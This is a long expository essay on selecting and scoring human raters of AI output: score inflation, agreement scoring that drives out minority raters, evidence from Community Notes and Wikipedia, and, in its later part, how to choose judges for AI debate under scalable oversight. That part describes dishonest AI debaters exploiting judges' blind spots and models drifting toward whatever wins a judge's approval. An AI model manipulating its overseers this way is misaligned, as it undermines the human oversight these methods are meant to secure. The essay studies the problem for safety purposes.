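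Stack Overflow argued that writing a good question takes skill and that it had undervalued that skill. That may justify giving askers more credit, but it doesn't show that they edit well. An AI company that revises its scoring formula could recalculate every rater's score but keep each rater's level the same until they pass a test under the new rules.

### Where inflation would enter AI rating

Reviewers are the most likely source of inflation, because their position is similar to that of the employers on the labour market. In the earlier example, losing a level cost a rater $450. If a reviewer feels even 5% of a colleague's loss, giving an honest verdict that costs the colleague a level feels like losing $22.50.

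The design proposed earlier makes this worse. To protect raters from unfair demotion, it audits every decision that would demote a rater, but only 10% of a reviewer's other decisions, so lenient verdicts usually go unchecked. To offset the $22.50, the employer would have to fine a reviewer $225 for each wrongly lenient verdict that an audit caught. It would be better to audit half of the approvals that keep a rater just above a threshold, which would cut the necessary fine to $45.

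Contracting firms may also inflate the quality figures they report to AI companies, since they earn money by supplying raters and lose it by rejecting them. Higher scores can be good for business even when they are less informative. Telang and colleagues studied a platform that changed how it displayed ratings in one neighbourhood, which raised the average rating. Purchases rose, but users tried fewer new sellers and sales became more concentrated among popular ones. An AI company can protect itself by mixing its own gold items into each firm's work.

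Leaked gold items also raise scores. If a weak rater already knows ten of the 20 answers, their chance of passing the earlier test rises from 12% to 75%. If half the raters in a pool are strong and everyone has seen those ten items, the share of strong raters among those who pass falls from 87% to 57%. The employer may not notice the problem, because average scores will have gone up.

The comparison between ratings and comments suggests a way to check for inflated scores. Suppose reviewers upheld 80% of raters' judgments two years ago and uphold 95% now. The employer could mix samples from both periods and have outside experts judge them without seeing the dates. If the experts uphold 80% of the old sample and 84% of the new one, better work explains 4 of the 15 points and lower standards explain the other 11. Changes in the experts' standards over time don't affect the result, because they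 judge both samples at once.

### Remedies and the harm they can do

Each cause needs a different remedy, and most remedies can hurt honest raters.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Harm it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Private verdicts | Reviewers don't want to hurt colleagues | Raters can't learn from a verdict or contest it |
| Ranking within a cohort | Nearly everyone scores near the top | Good raters miss out when their colleagues are also good |
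| Giving old work less weight | Points pile up with age | People who return from leave have little recent evidence |
| Fresh gold items | Answers leak | A harder batch makes honest raters look worse |
| Thresholds set by measured error | Scores slowly drift upwards | A rater can lose a level without doing worse work |
| Scoring the reviewers | Reviewers approve poor work | Reviewers may invent faults to look strict |

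Private ratings on the labour market began to inflate once they affected freelancers' prospects, and a company that used private verdicts to decide promotions should expect the same. It could instead set aside a small random sample of reviews that affect nobody's score, and tell reviewers that these don't count. If reviewers uphold 85% of judgments in that sample and 95% elsewhere, the 10-point difference roughly measures their leniency, though some may take less care when nothing depends on the verdict.

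Making it harder to retaliate has had mixed results. In an experiment described in the 2020 draft, Airbnb began to reveal hosts' and guests' reviews at the same time, and the share of five-star ratings fell by only 1.2%. eBay went further and stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) found that buyers became more satisfied while sellers left at the same rate as before, so the remaining sellers had probably started to behave better.

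**Clearer scales.** In INFORMS's *Five-Star Rating?* (2022), Horton said that reputation systems as now designed "sow the seeds of their own irrelevance". A randomised trial described in *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (Garg and Johari, 2019) gives some reason for hope. The same labour market had added an extra question to its feedback form. Some employers answered on a numerical scale. Others chose from phrases such as "Best Freelancer I've Hired" or adjectives such as "Fantastic!", and most of the options were positive.

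Employers gave 80.6% of freelancers the top rating on the numerical scale, but fewer than 35.8% on each of the verbal scales. Garg and Johari's explanation is that people see nothing dishonest in giving five stars for ordinary work, because everyone does it, but they know when someone isn't the best freelancer they have hired. Employers were also up to 30.8% more likely to rehire a freelancer after giving the top verbal rating than after giving the top numerical one, though any scale with a stricter top rating would produce some of that difference. The verbal ratings didn't inflate during the test, but the labour market's star ratings had taken years to peak, so the verbal ratings might have inflated in a longer test.

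An AI company could ask reviewers whether a written critique is among the best they have read that month. This kind of scale wouldn't help when reviewers only decide whether to uphold or overturn a judgment.

Ranking raters under a fixed quota keeps scores spread out. The US Army, for example, lets senior officers give the label "most qualified" to at most half of the officers they rate. But if 20 raters are each correct 85% of the time, promoting the top five rewards luck.

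Quotas on individual verdicts are worse. A reviewer who must find five faults in every 50 judgments will often have to invent or ignore some, because even if batches average five faults, a random one can easily contain two or eight. Ranking makes most sense when places are limited anyway, such as when a company needs only ten new reviewers.

**Giving old work less weight** does not address lenient reviews. The labour market displayed a freelancer's rating for the last six months more prominently than the lifetime rating, and ratings still inflated.

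Replacing the gold items stops raters from benefiting from leaks, but the new items may be harder or easier than the old ones. To check, the employer can give both sets to a few trusted raters who haven't seen either. If they get 88% of the old items right and 84% of the new ones, the new set is about four points harder, and the pass mark should fall by the same amount.

The employer can adjust the pass mark by regularly checking how accurate people with a given review score are on fresh gold items. Suppose raters who scored about 90% were right on 85% of fresh items last year but only 78% this year. If those who now score 95% are right on 85%, the threshold should move to 95%. People who already hold the level should get a paid retest before they lose it. This method works only while there is room to raise the threshold, because no threshold can separate people who all have perfect scores.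 On the labour market, more than 80% of ratings between 2014 and 2016 fell in the top quarter of a star.

**Scoring the reviewers.** A marketplace has difficulty paying for honest ratings because it can't easily tell which ones are honest. An AI company can find out from the planted mistakes described earlier, and it can compare reviewers because their work is assigned at random. If most reviewers uphold about 88% of judgments and one upholds 98% of 1,000, luck can't explain the difference. But the company shouldn't reward reviewers for staying near the average, because if most of them are too lenient, the strict reviewer may be the only one doing the job properly. It should send a sample of the unusual reviewer's decisions to experts and score the reviewer by the share they confirm.

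## How agreement scoring drives out minority views

Consensus-based scoring, which rewards raters for agreeing with the overall verdict, can push out careful people even when nobody cheats. Suppose a company collects yes-or-no judgments from a large pool of raters, of whom 70% belong to one group and 30% to another. The groups disagree on 20% of the items, perhaps because they differ in politics, age or country. Every rater reports their own group's view 90% of the time and gives the opposite answer by mistake the other 10%.

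The larger group decides the verdict, so its members match it 90% of the time. Minority raters do just as well on the items where the groups agree, but on disputed items they match the verdict only when they slip:

agreement = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

An 80% threshold therefore keeps the majority and removes the minority, although both groups are equally careful. With 100 scored items, only about one minority rater in ten would reach the threshold by luck.

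Careless members of the majority can still pass the same threshold. A rater who tosses a coin on a quarter of the items without reading them, and judges the rest with normal care, still scores 80%. The company therefore keeps this rater while dropping a rater with minority views who reads every item.

The change also affects the model. The majority's view gets 66% of votes on a disputed item before the minority leaves and 90% afterwards. A reward model fitted to those votes would score the two answers about 0.7 apart in the first case and 2.2 apart in the second, so after the minority leaves it would treat a contested question as nearly settled. If the company instead takes the majority vote of five random raters, the minority's view wins 22% of disputed items before the minority leaves and fewer than 1% afterwards.

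A minority rater who wants to stay can give the answer they expect from the majority. Doing this on three in eight disputed items is enough to reach 80% agreement. The pool would then look as diverse as before, but the ratings would no longer show what the minority thinks.

### What happened on Community Notes

The best evidence that people do this comes from Community Notes. The programme already had active raters when X introduced Rating Impact, its score for agreement with the final verdict, in September 2022. Alimohammadi and colleagues treated the change as a natural experiment and compared ratings from before and after 1 October.

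X doesn't publish raters' viewpoints, so the researchers estimated them for each week between June 2022 and May 2023 by running X's public code on all ratings up to that week. The minority is the side of the viewpoint axis with fewer raters. Its share fell from 41.6% to 36.2% after the change, while the majority's rose from 58.4% to 63.1%. Among raters who stayed on the minority side, the average distance from the centre also fell, from 0.52 to 0.41.

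New raters joining could have caused part of this, so the researchers separated raters who were active before October from those who joined between October and January. Among the early raters, the minority's share fell from 31.4% in the last months of 2022 to 24.8% after January. Among the newcomers, who had never rated under the old rules, it hardly changed, going from 50.3% to 49.5%. With a later version of X's code, the fall among early raters was 3 percentage points instead of 6.6.

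Another test followed 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the change. For each rating, the researchers multiplied the rater's viewpoint by the note's, which gives a positive number when the two are on the same side. The correlation between this product and the rating fell from 0.792 before the change to 0.525 after it, so people's side predicted their ratings much less well.

Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as strategic conformity, but trying to match the final verdict might also have led raters to judge notes on their merits, because a note needs approval from both sides to be rated "helpful". If that were the whole explanation, X's formula should have kept predicting ratings well, because it includes a term for each note's quality. Instead, its error in predicting the next week's ratings rose by 76%. That counts somewhat against this more encouraging explanation,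 although an influx of new raters and notes would also have made prediction harder.

Before the change, about 6% of posts had a first note that eventually reached "helpful" status, whatever the topic. Afterwards, the figure was 12.6% for controversial topics and 19.9% for the rest. Minority raters also gave a smaller share of their ratings to controversial notes, by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters. They did not rate less overall, so they seem to have moved to safer subjects, a shift that an employer would miss by only counting active raters.

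Deciding which topics were controversial was difficult. The researchers' list includes the rivalry between the footballers Messi and Ronaldo but not climate change. Their main method for sorting notes left 64% without a topic, and it agreed with either of two AI classifiers on only about 11% of the notes that both had sorted. Still, controversial notes also fell behind when the AI classifiers sorted them, and when the researchers ignored topics and defined controversy by the notes' estimated viewpoints.

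The study is observational, since the new rule applied to everyone at once. X also relaxed its definition of "helpful" at about the same time. The looser definition probably explains why more notes of both kinds succeeded, and it may have helped uncontroversial notes more if many of them had been just below the old threshold. It doesn't explain why early raters changed sides, but other events might. The programme began showing notes to all US users in October 2022, Elon Musk bought the company that month, and midterm elections followed in November. The viewpoints are also relative positions, so thousands of new ratings could have shifted the axis. Conformity is the most natural explanation for the whole pattern, but the study can't rule out the others.

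### Why more ratings don't help

To work out what conformity would do to the verdicts, Alimohammadi and colleagues built a mathematical model. A rater in it dislikes departing from their own judgment and also dislikes departing from the verdict they expect. The best compromise is

report = ρ × own judgment + (1 − ρ) × expected verdict

Here ρ is the weight the rater puts on honesty, and it is assumed to be lower for more controversial notes. Suppose a rater thinks a note deserves 0.9 out of 1 but expects a verdict of 0.2. The rater reports 0.76 if the note is uncontroversial, with ρ = 0.8, and 0.48 if it is controversial, with ρ = 0.4.

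If all raters are honest, the estimates of note quality approach the true values as the numbers of raters and notes grow. Alimohammadi and colleagues proved that if raters conform, the estimates for at least some notes settle on wrong values. For those notes, collecting more ratings makes the company more confident in a wrong estimate.

Conformity also hides the people who conform. In the model, a rater's estimated viewpoint is on average

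estimated viewpoint = w × true viewpoint + (1 − w) × c

where w is the average of ρ, counting divisive notes more heavily, and c is the viewpoint that the expected verdicts favour. With w = 0.7 and c = 0.5, a rater whose true viewpoint is −0.2 appears at +0.01, on the majority's side. A company that checked its pool's diversity in this way would count too few minority raters.

These results follow from assuming that people conform, so they don't add to the evidence that they do.

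### Rewarding steady raters

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose to score raters by how steady they are instead of how often they agree. Their method has two stages. It first fits X's usual formula, which allows for each rater's leniency and viewpoint, and measures how far each rating falls from the formula's prediction. It then fits the formula again, giving each rater the weight

weight = 1 / (average squared error of the predictions for that rater)

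A rater whose ratings typically differ from the prediction by 0.1 gets a weight of 100, and one whose ratings typically differ by 0.3 gets a weight of 11. A rater who always disagrees with the majority in the same way is easy to predict, so they keep their influence.

The researchers tested this on about a year of ratings from mid-2023. The weighted version reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7% and the median error by 28%. They also proved that, among methods of this kind, theirs gives the most precise estimates when there are many honest raters. They did not show whether it would make raters more honest.

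This kind of weighting favours pure partisans because they are predictable. Goyal and colleagues make this criticism in general, without discussing the two-stage method. They add that a thoughtful rater whose politics don't fit on a single axis looks erratic. In their data, weights of this kind rose sharply with the strength of a rater's partisanship.

Alimohammadi and colleagues cap the weight at 10,000, so an account whose ratings the formula predicted almost perfectly could count as much as 900 people whose ratings typically differ from its predictions by 0.3.

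Goyal and colleagues' own score, sensitivity, had almost no correlation with the strength of people's views (−0.075), and its average was nearly the same on both sides (0.976 and 1.009). So it doesn't favour partisans or either side.

But it may still penalize some dissent, because it rewards ratings that follow a note's estimated quality, and that estimate comes from the raters themselves. Goyal and colleagues reply that an expert who spots a flaw others miss will gain influence once later ratings prove the expert right. This could happen with a news story as more facts come out. It is much less likely with a comparison of two chatbot answers, which a few people judge once and nobody looks at again. A company could use sensitivity to decide whose work to check first, but shouldn't demote anyone because of it.

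### People who leave before they have a score

A record of promotions and demotions covers only people who stayed long enough to have one. Ford, Smith and colleagues, in *Paradise Unplugged* (2016), reported that women made up only 5.8% of Stack Overflow's contributors. They interviewed 22 women, including some who had never posted and one who ranked among the site's top 100 members, and identified 14 barriers to taking part. Some feared they weren't qualified enough or disliked the site's size and negativity. People who never post get no votes, so these barriers don't show up in the site's points.

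Researchers disagree about how much the points themselves are to blame. *Gender differences in participation and reward on Stack Overflow* (Hannak, May and Wachs, 2019) found that differences in activity and in how the site rewards it explain most of the gap in success between men and women. Men gave more answers and earned more per answer, while women asked more questions and earned more per question. Brooke's *Trouble in programmer's paradise* studied 11 years of activity, using usernames to infer gender. It concludes, as quoted in *Gender Bias and Reputation on Stack Overflow* (Zeldman, 2022), that women "are not disadvantaged by their own actions" but by a scoring structure that hides sexism. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a woman may write fewer answers because of how people treated her earlier ones.

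Hannak and colleagues calculated that a different scoring system could halve the reputation gap. Stack Overflow later doubled the points for question upvotes, which probably helped because women ask many questions. But the change also made total reputation a poorer measure of who can answer questions well. Keeping a separate record for each privilege would avoid that trade-off.

Wikipedia lost many newcomers after it tightened its quality control. The number of active editors on the English edition peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then declined. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) looked at newcomers whose first edits showed they were trying to help. Their share of all newcomers held steady, but fewer and fewer of them were still editing two to six months later. Having early edits rejected strongly predicted leaving, especially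 if the editor who rejected them used an automated tool. By mid-2008, 75% of new users received their first message through such tools.

*Investigating Deletion in Wikipedia* (2013) cites a finding that, among people whose first edit created an article, those whose article was deleted were more than six times as likely to leave immediately. Some had probably come only to advertise something, so rejection didn't cause all of these departures.

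Friendlier tools have not solved the problem. *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (2023) describes a controlled trial of a homepage with suggested tasks on 27 Wikipedias in languages other than English. According to *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026), the trial covered 244,060 people, and the homepage led slightly more of them to make a first edit but no more to stay. An earlier feature, which let newcomers report how their editing was going and get replies from experienced editors, did slightly better.

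Making newcomers wait for approval seems to do less damage than rejecting their work. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (2022) studied 17 Wikipedias that began checking some edits before publishing them. Newcomers became very slightly less likely to return, and neither the quantity nor the quality of their work clearly changed. This is mildly reassuring for an employer who plans to hold back new raters' judgments until those raters have proved themselves.

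New raters also need feedback, and agreement scoring makes that feedback harsher for the minority. In the 70/30 example, suppose the employer shows each new rater how their first ten judgments compare with the verdict. About half of the minority raters will see at least three judgments marked wrong, compared with 7% of majority raters. If some of these minority raters quit, the demotion figures will not include them. The employer should therefore compare the groups at every stage, from application to departure, and leave disputed items out of newcomers' feedback.

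### How much AI raters differ

The 70/30 example assumes that groups of raters see AI answers differently, and two large datasets suggest that they do. For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues asked 1,500 people in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and rate the answers, and the models' ranking depended partly on who rated them. DICES, which Google researchers released in 2023, contains many ratings of each chatbot conversation from people of known gender, age and ethnicity. How safe raters judged the conversations to be varied with these traits and with where they lived.

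Differences between groups don't make individuals predictable. Suppose one group rates an answer 60 out of 100 on average and another rates it 50, with a standard deviation of 25 within each group. A random member of the first group would rate the answer higher than a random member of the second only about 61% of the time. Choosing raters by age or gender is therefore an imprecise way to get a range of opinions.

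Removing inconsistent raters shifts average ratings, and it can do so without targeting any group. Ghafouri and colleagues studied this in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a newer dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the difference between consistent and inconsistent raters. Yet in PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters judged the requests considerably more harmful than the other half did. A company that kept only the consistent raters would probably make its chatbot more cautious without intending to.

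Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that unstable judgments tend to be permissive. The scale may partly explain this, because someone who gives every request 100 is perfectly consistent and as strict as possible, while someone who uses the middle of the scale has more room to vary.

### Comparing the remedies

Some remedies change how a company selects its raters, and others change how it combines their votes. The table shows each remedy applied to the 70/30 example.

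| Remedy | Effect in the 70/30 example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold for the minority | A mark of 68% is as demanding for them as 80% is for the majority | Needs far more scored items |
| Scoring against the rater's own group | Careful raters in both groups score 90% | A voting ring can pass as a group |
| Quota | The minority keeps 30% of the places | It still loses most disputed items |
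| Bridging | Disputed items get no verdict | The model learns little about them |
| Jury learning | The company decides how many votes each group gets | That choice can decide the result |
| Scoring only factual items | Careful raters in both groups score 90% | Says little about care on questions of taste |

Lowering the threshold is the simplest change, but it works badly. A majority rater who tosses a coin on a quarter of the items drops from a score of 90% to 80%, while a minority rater who does the same drops only from 74% to 68%, because their careful judgments already disagree with many verdicts. Telling careful raters from careless ones, with a 5% chance of misclassifying either kind, therefore takes about 620 scored items in the minority, compared with about 130 in the majority.

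Scoring people against their own group restores the ten-point difference, but the company has to know who belongs to which group, and raters may not want to disclose their politics or religion to an employer. The company could instead infer the groups from patterns of agreement, but a ring of 20 colluding accounts would then look like a small community, because colluding raters agree with each other even more than honest members of a minority do.

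Quotas guarantee places to groups that scoring would otherwise remove, and the company can still pick the most careful people within each group. But quotas require large pools. Two genders, three age bands, five ethnic groups and four regions make 120 combinations, while OpenAI used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. In a pool that small, a group with 3% of the places has one member, whose personal tastes then represent the whole group. A minority with a quota can also still be outvoted. If it has 30% of the pool and five randomly chosen raters vote on each item, it loses about 84% of the items on which it disagrees with the majority.

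Bridging addresses influence directly by favouring answers that both groups like. Suppose 95% of the majority and 20% of the minority approve of answer A, while 70% of each group approve of answer B. A has higher overall approval, at 72.5% against 70%. A bridging rule that ranks answers by their approval in the less favourable group picks B, because B's lower figure is 70% and A's is 20%. This suits questions that have a broadly acceptable answer. When each group wants something the other rejects, the company gets no verdict, or perhaps a bland answer that nobody much likes.

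Bridging also doesn't protect raters from agreement scoring. X was already using a bridging formula to reach verdicts when it introduced Rating Impact, and minority raters still moved towards the majority. New accounts create another difficulty because, as Goyal and colleagues explain, X's formula places people with few ratings near the middle of the viewpoint axis. So someone who opens an account to support one side at first looks like a neutral judge, whose opinion is especially valuable.

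Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, trains a model to predict how each rater would judge an item. The developer then chooses the make-up of a jury, for example by giving more seats to the people a comment might hurt. The software fills the seats with raters from the data and combines their predicted votes. When people who work on such systems chose their own juries in a trial, 14% of the results differed from the ordinary ones.

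On a disputed item in the 70/30 example, a jury with eight members from the majority and four from the minority gives the majority's view an average of 7.6 votes out of 12. With six from each group, the average is a tie. The result therefore depends heavily on how the seats are divided, and jury learning doesn't determine the right division. It makes the developer choose one openly, whereas a plain majority vote leaves the decision to whoever happened to sign up. Jury learning also depends on careful selection of raters, because if a threshold has already removed the minority, nobody is left from whom to learn how they would vote.

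A company could also keep the votes instead of reducing them to a verdict, so that the reward model learns that 66% of people prefer an answer, not just that it won. Coyne recommends this when raters serve as evidence of what a community thinks, because the company then wants to know how opinion is divided. Coyne adds that weighting votes by group may be justified for such questions, or when raters have real authority, but probably not when they are only standing in for the designers.

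Scoring only factual items seems the best starting point for deciding promotions. Careful members of both groups pass at the same rate, and nobody has to state their politics. The company can add repeated items to check that people also take care on questions of taste, and can later use bridging or a jury to combine the votes. Someone still has to decide which questions are factual, and people argue about that too.

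### When the minority is wrong

All this assumes that minority raters have a view worth keeping, but some disagreement is error. In PRISM, one person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions to the same exchange, in which a user said "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help. In PluriHarms, one rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to another version of the request.

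These are extreme cases, but the problem is common. Ghafouri and colleagues compared pairs of scores that the same person had given to very similar material, and found that the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of PRISM pairs and 36% of PluriHarms pairs. They also examined 44 PRISM cases in which someone had given identical material scores at least that far apart. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of these cases, often because the material was too trivial, and attributed only one to a real but unsettled opinion. Protecting every dissenting vote would therefore mean protecting many that don't reflect a real preference.

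Repeated items can usually separate a careless rater from a dissenting one. In the 70/30 example, a majority rater who tosses a coin on 40% of the items agrees with the verdict 74% of the time, as often as a careful minority rater does. If both see the same items twice and their lapses fall at random, the careful rater repeats the same answer 82% of the time and the careless one about 62%. With around 50 repeated items, there would be a 5% risk of mistaking either one for the other.

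Consistency can't show whether a belief is true. Suppose 30% of raters believe that antibiotics cure colds. They will answer consistently and agree with each other. Scoring them against their own group would promote them, a quota would reserve places for them, and bridging would prevent a verdict against them. Goyal and colleagues argue that unequal influence is fair in such cases because the aim is to combine information, not to hold a vote. Their argument is persuasive for factual questions like this one, but much less so for questions like how a chatbot should talk about religion.

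People can also exploit protections meant for minorities. If a quota makes it easier for members of some group to get work, applicants have a reason to claim membership, and a contracting firm with places to fill has little reason to check. Strict checks would be intrusive, and for political views there is no document to inspect. Organised raters could join under a label that gives them more votes on the topic they want to influence. Requiring everyone to pass the same factual test limits the damage from careless or ignorant impostors, but it won't stop a capable person who lies about their background.

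If everyone who writes the answer key for the factual test comes from the majority, they may include some of the majority's opinions as facts. The employer can have a few members of each group review the key, and drop any item on which well-informed people from the two groups still disagree.

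## Selecting people to judge work they cannot fully check

Even a fair answer key covers only questions whose answers somebody knows. In scalable oversight, an employer has to choose people to judge work that nobody can fully check, with only their records on easier work to go by. A rater might earn a reputation by spotting wrong medication doses and then get a say in whether an AI's design for a whole drug trial is sound, even though the employer can't be sure the skill carries over.

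*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) raised this problem for debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Training rewards the systems for winning, so debate encourages honesty only if judges usually side with the truth.

Irving and Askell suspected that a judge above some threshold of ability can follow an honest debater through reasoning the judge could never have produced alone, but that debaters learn to exploit the biases of a judge below it. They called this an intuition and warned that the threshold might vary widely between questions. If they are right, selecting judges matters more in debate than in ordinary rating, where a slightly worse rater adds slightly more noise. Safety plans based on debate still depend on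 human judges. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists "good human input" among its four main ingredients.

Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could find or train "superjudges". They left open whether any test can identify good judges, and whether people who judge well in one field also judge well in others. Expertise often doesn't transfer between fields, but they thought skill at weighing arguments might transfer.

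In one of Irving and Askell's informal trials, two debaters argued about a question in theoretical computer science in front of a layperson, who sided with the dishonest debater. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never realised it. Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout the next debate, which solved the problem. So a judge's record depends partly on the format, and a good record in one format may not hold in another.

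### Experiments with human judges

Early experiments made answers checkable by hiding a text from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people debated questions about stories that the judge had only limited access to. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who argued for one answer and was wrong half the time. Later work with AI judges found that when no text was hidden, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly.

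In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human judges without a hidden text. They recruited 507 people online to judge claims about ten little-known technologies, and arranged for about half to start with a mistaken view of the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each claim in three short turns per side. The table shows how often the verdicts were right, compared with 50% for guessing.

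| What the judges had | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser, assigned the true or the false answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, then a majority vote in small groups | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| A debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gain from debate alone looks larger than it is, because those judges started below 50%, and changing their minds at random would have moved their score up towards 50%. The 57.6% is 53 correct verdicts out of 92, and 92 people guessing at random would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Adding the participants who read a debate and later discussed it in groups raises the figure to 61.3%, which is hard to attribute to chance. Debate probably does help, but judges were still wrong nearly four times in ten.

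Group discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the judges had discussed it, so an employer could skip this step and combine separate votes. Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. The employer could accept those verdicts and send the others to more people.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied a simpler kind of help. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People answered alone, questioned an older OpenAI chatbot that they knew was usually but not always right, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% accuracy of the chatbot's first answers.

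Anyone who had copied the chatbot's first answers would therefore have been more accurate than the average participant. A system that promoted people for accuracy would promote these copiers, who add nothing to the chatbot's judgment.

A better score averages accuracy when the chatbot's first answer was right with accuracy when it was wrong. Participants ended up right about 82% of the time when it was right and in 72 of the 192 cases (37.5%) when it was wrong, for an average of about 60%. Someone who always copied the chatbot's first answer would get 100% and 0%, for an average of 50%, and so drops below the typical participant.

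Even the 37.5% figure overstates the participants' skill. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations and found that in 20 of them the chatbot had switched to the right answer on its own. In 40, people had caught it in a contradiction, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Those 40 are about one in five of the cases where the chatbot's first answer was wrong, and they show the skill an overseer most needs.

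These experiments can't establish how much judges differ or whether those who start well stay ahead, which is what an employer would most like to know. Carro and colleagues showed each person only one debate. With four questions per person, about a quarter of participants would get a perfect score even if everyone had the same 71% chance of answering each question correctly.

Recchia and colleagues looked for tests that predict who judges well. Accuracy correlated weakly with scores on a test of numeracy (0.25) and a test of formal logic (0.15), and not significantly with scores on two other reasoning tests. The true correlations may be higher, because each person answered so few questions that luck would obscure much of any real relationship. Even so, these results give an employer little reason to replace a track record with an entrance exam.

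### Forecasters who stayed good

Forecasting tournaments tracked people long enough to measure lasting skill. From 2011, a US intelligence research agency ran a contest on questions such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by a set date. The Good Judgment Project, a university team, beat its rivals in each of the first two years. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 of the team's forecasts, by 743 people on 199 events, and found that individual skill was "surprisingly consistent over time".

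The contest used the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened. For a yes-or-no question,

Brier score = (forecast for yes − outcome for yes)² + (forecast for no − outcome for no)²

where an outcome is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 75% chance. If it happens, the score is (0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)², or 0.125. If it doesn't, the score is 1.125.

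The score is proper, meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 75% and says so expects a score of 0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 1.125, or 0.375. Reporting either certainty or 50% would give a worse expected score of 0.5.

Each year the Good Judgment Project put its top 2% of forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. About 70% of them kept that status from one year to the next, and the correlation between all forecasters' performance in consecutive years was 0.65, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews a later analysis in which forecasters' ranks in consecutive seasons correlated at only 0.37 and 0.44.

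Both sets of figures indicate real skill, but an employer would expect different performance from each. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.65 means that the average member of the top 2% will perform at about the 94th percentile next season, while a correlation of 0.44 means about the 86th. Selection also doesn't fully explain the superforecasters' later success, because they got stimulating teammates as well as a title. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* concludes that they were "partly discovered and partly created".

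Credentials were a much worse guide to forecasting skill than track records. In one medical study that Atanasov and Himmelstein review, doctors who had worked on a clinical trial predicted its results no better than outsiders. Among political experts, the more famous ones tended to be more overconfident. This should worry firms that recruit raters by profession, though a doctor may still be better than a layperson at spotting a wrong dose.

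Track records work in forecasting because everyone eventually learns whether the event happened, so scores don't depend on a reviewer's opinion. Forecasters also answer many questions, and organisers can adjust for difficulty because many people answer the same ones. In another analysis that Atanasov and Himmelstein describe, researchers randomly split each person's questions into two halves of about 21 each, and scores on the two halves had a correlation of 0.75.

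Skill at judging debates would take longer to detect than skill at forecasting, because a verdict for one side contains less information than a probability that the forecaster keeps updating. Suppose judges are right 60% of the time on average and their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Each judge would need nearly 300 verdicts in each half to reach the same correlation of 0.75. If the standard deviation were 10 points, each judge would need about 70. Planning such a programme properly therefore requires measuring that spread.

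### When skill carries over

The closest evidence on whether skill transfers comes from Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, which Atanasov and Himmelstein also review. Tetlock measured calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies. The correlation between experts' calibration on short-term and long-term questions was 0.53, and the correlation between their calibration inside and outside their speciality was 0.39. So part of the skill carried over, perhaps more than these figures suggest, because luck in either set of scores lowers a correlation.

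A correlation of 0.39 gives an employer only a small gain in accuracy by itself. Suppose that for the same judges, whose accuracy averages 60% with a standard deviation of 5 points, scores on checkable tasks correlate at 0.39 with accuracy on uncheckable ones. Promoting the top tenth would raise average accuracy on the uncheckable tasks from 60% to about 63%. If the judges' errors are independent, a majority vote of five unselected judges would raise it to 68%, and a majority vote of five promoted judges would raise it to 74%.

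The difficulty is selecting judges who don't share the same blind spots. Voudouris argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer an argument towards a judge's blind spots, and that a jury helps only when the jurors don't share them. If the jurors do share them, combining their votes can make the error worse. Promoting everyone on the same test could make shared blind spots more likely, because it may select people who think alike.

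A model trained on a judge's verdicts drifts towards whatever wins that judge's approval. Forecasters don't face this danger, because world events don't change to suit their weaknesses. A judge who was right 80% of the time against last year's model may do much worse against one trained on a year of that judge's decisions. A judge's track record therefore has to come from debates with the current model, or one at least as persuasive.

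An employer can partly measure how well judges' skill transfers to harder work by sorting checkable tasks into grades of difficulty. It could promote judges based on their first-grade scores, then test them on the second and third grades, where experts know the answers but the judges don't. If, for example, first-grade scores correlate at 0.6 with second-grade scores and 0.4 with third-grade scores, the employer should expect an even weaker correlation on work beyond the third grade. Nobody can score that work, so a promotion always involves some extrapolation. The extrapolation is safer when the harder task involves the same activity, such as checking whether a cited source supports a claim, than when the judge has to assess a whole research plan.

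### Building a record on hard tasks

Hard tasks need answers that the judge can't see but the employer can obtain. There are several places to get them.

| Source of the answer | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Will this software change cause a fault within three months? | The contract may end first |
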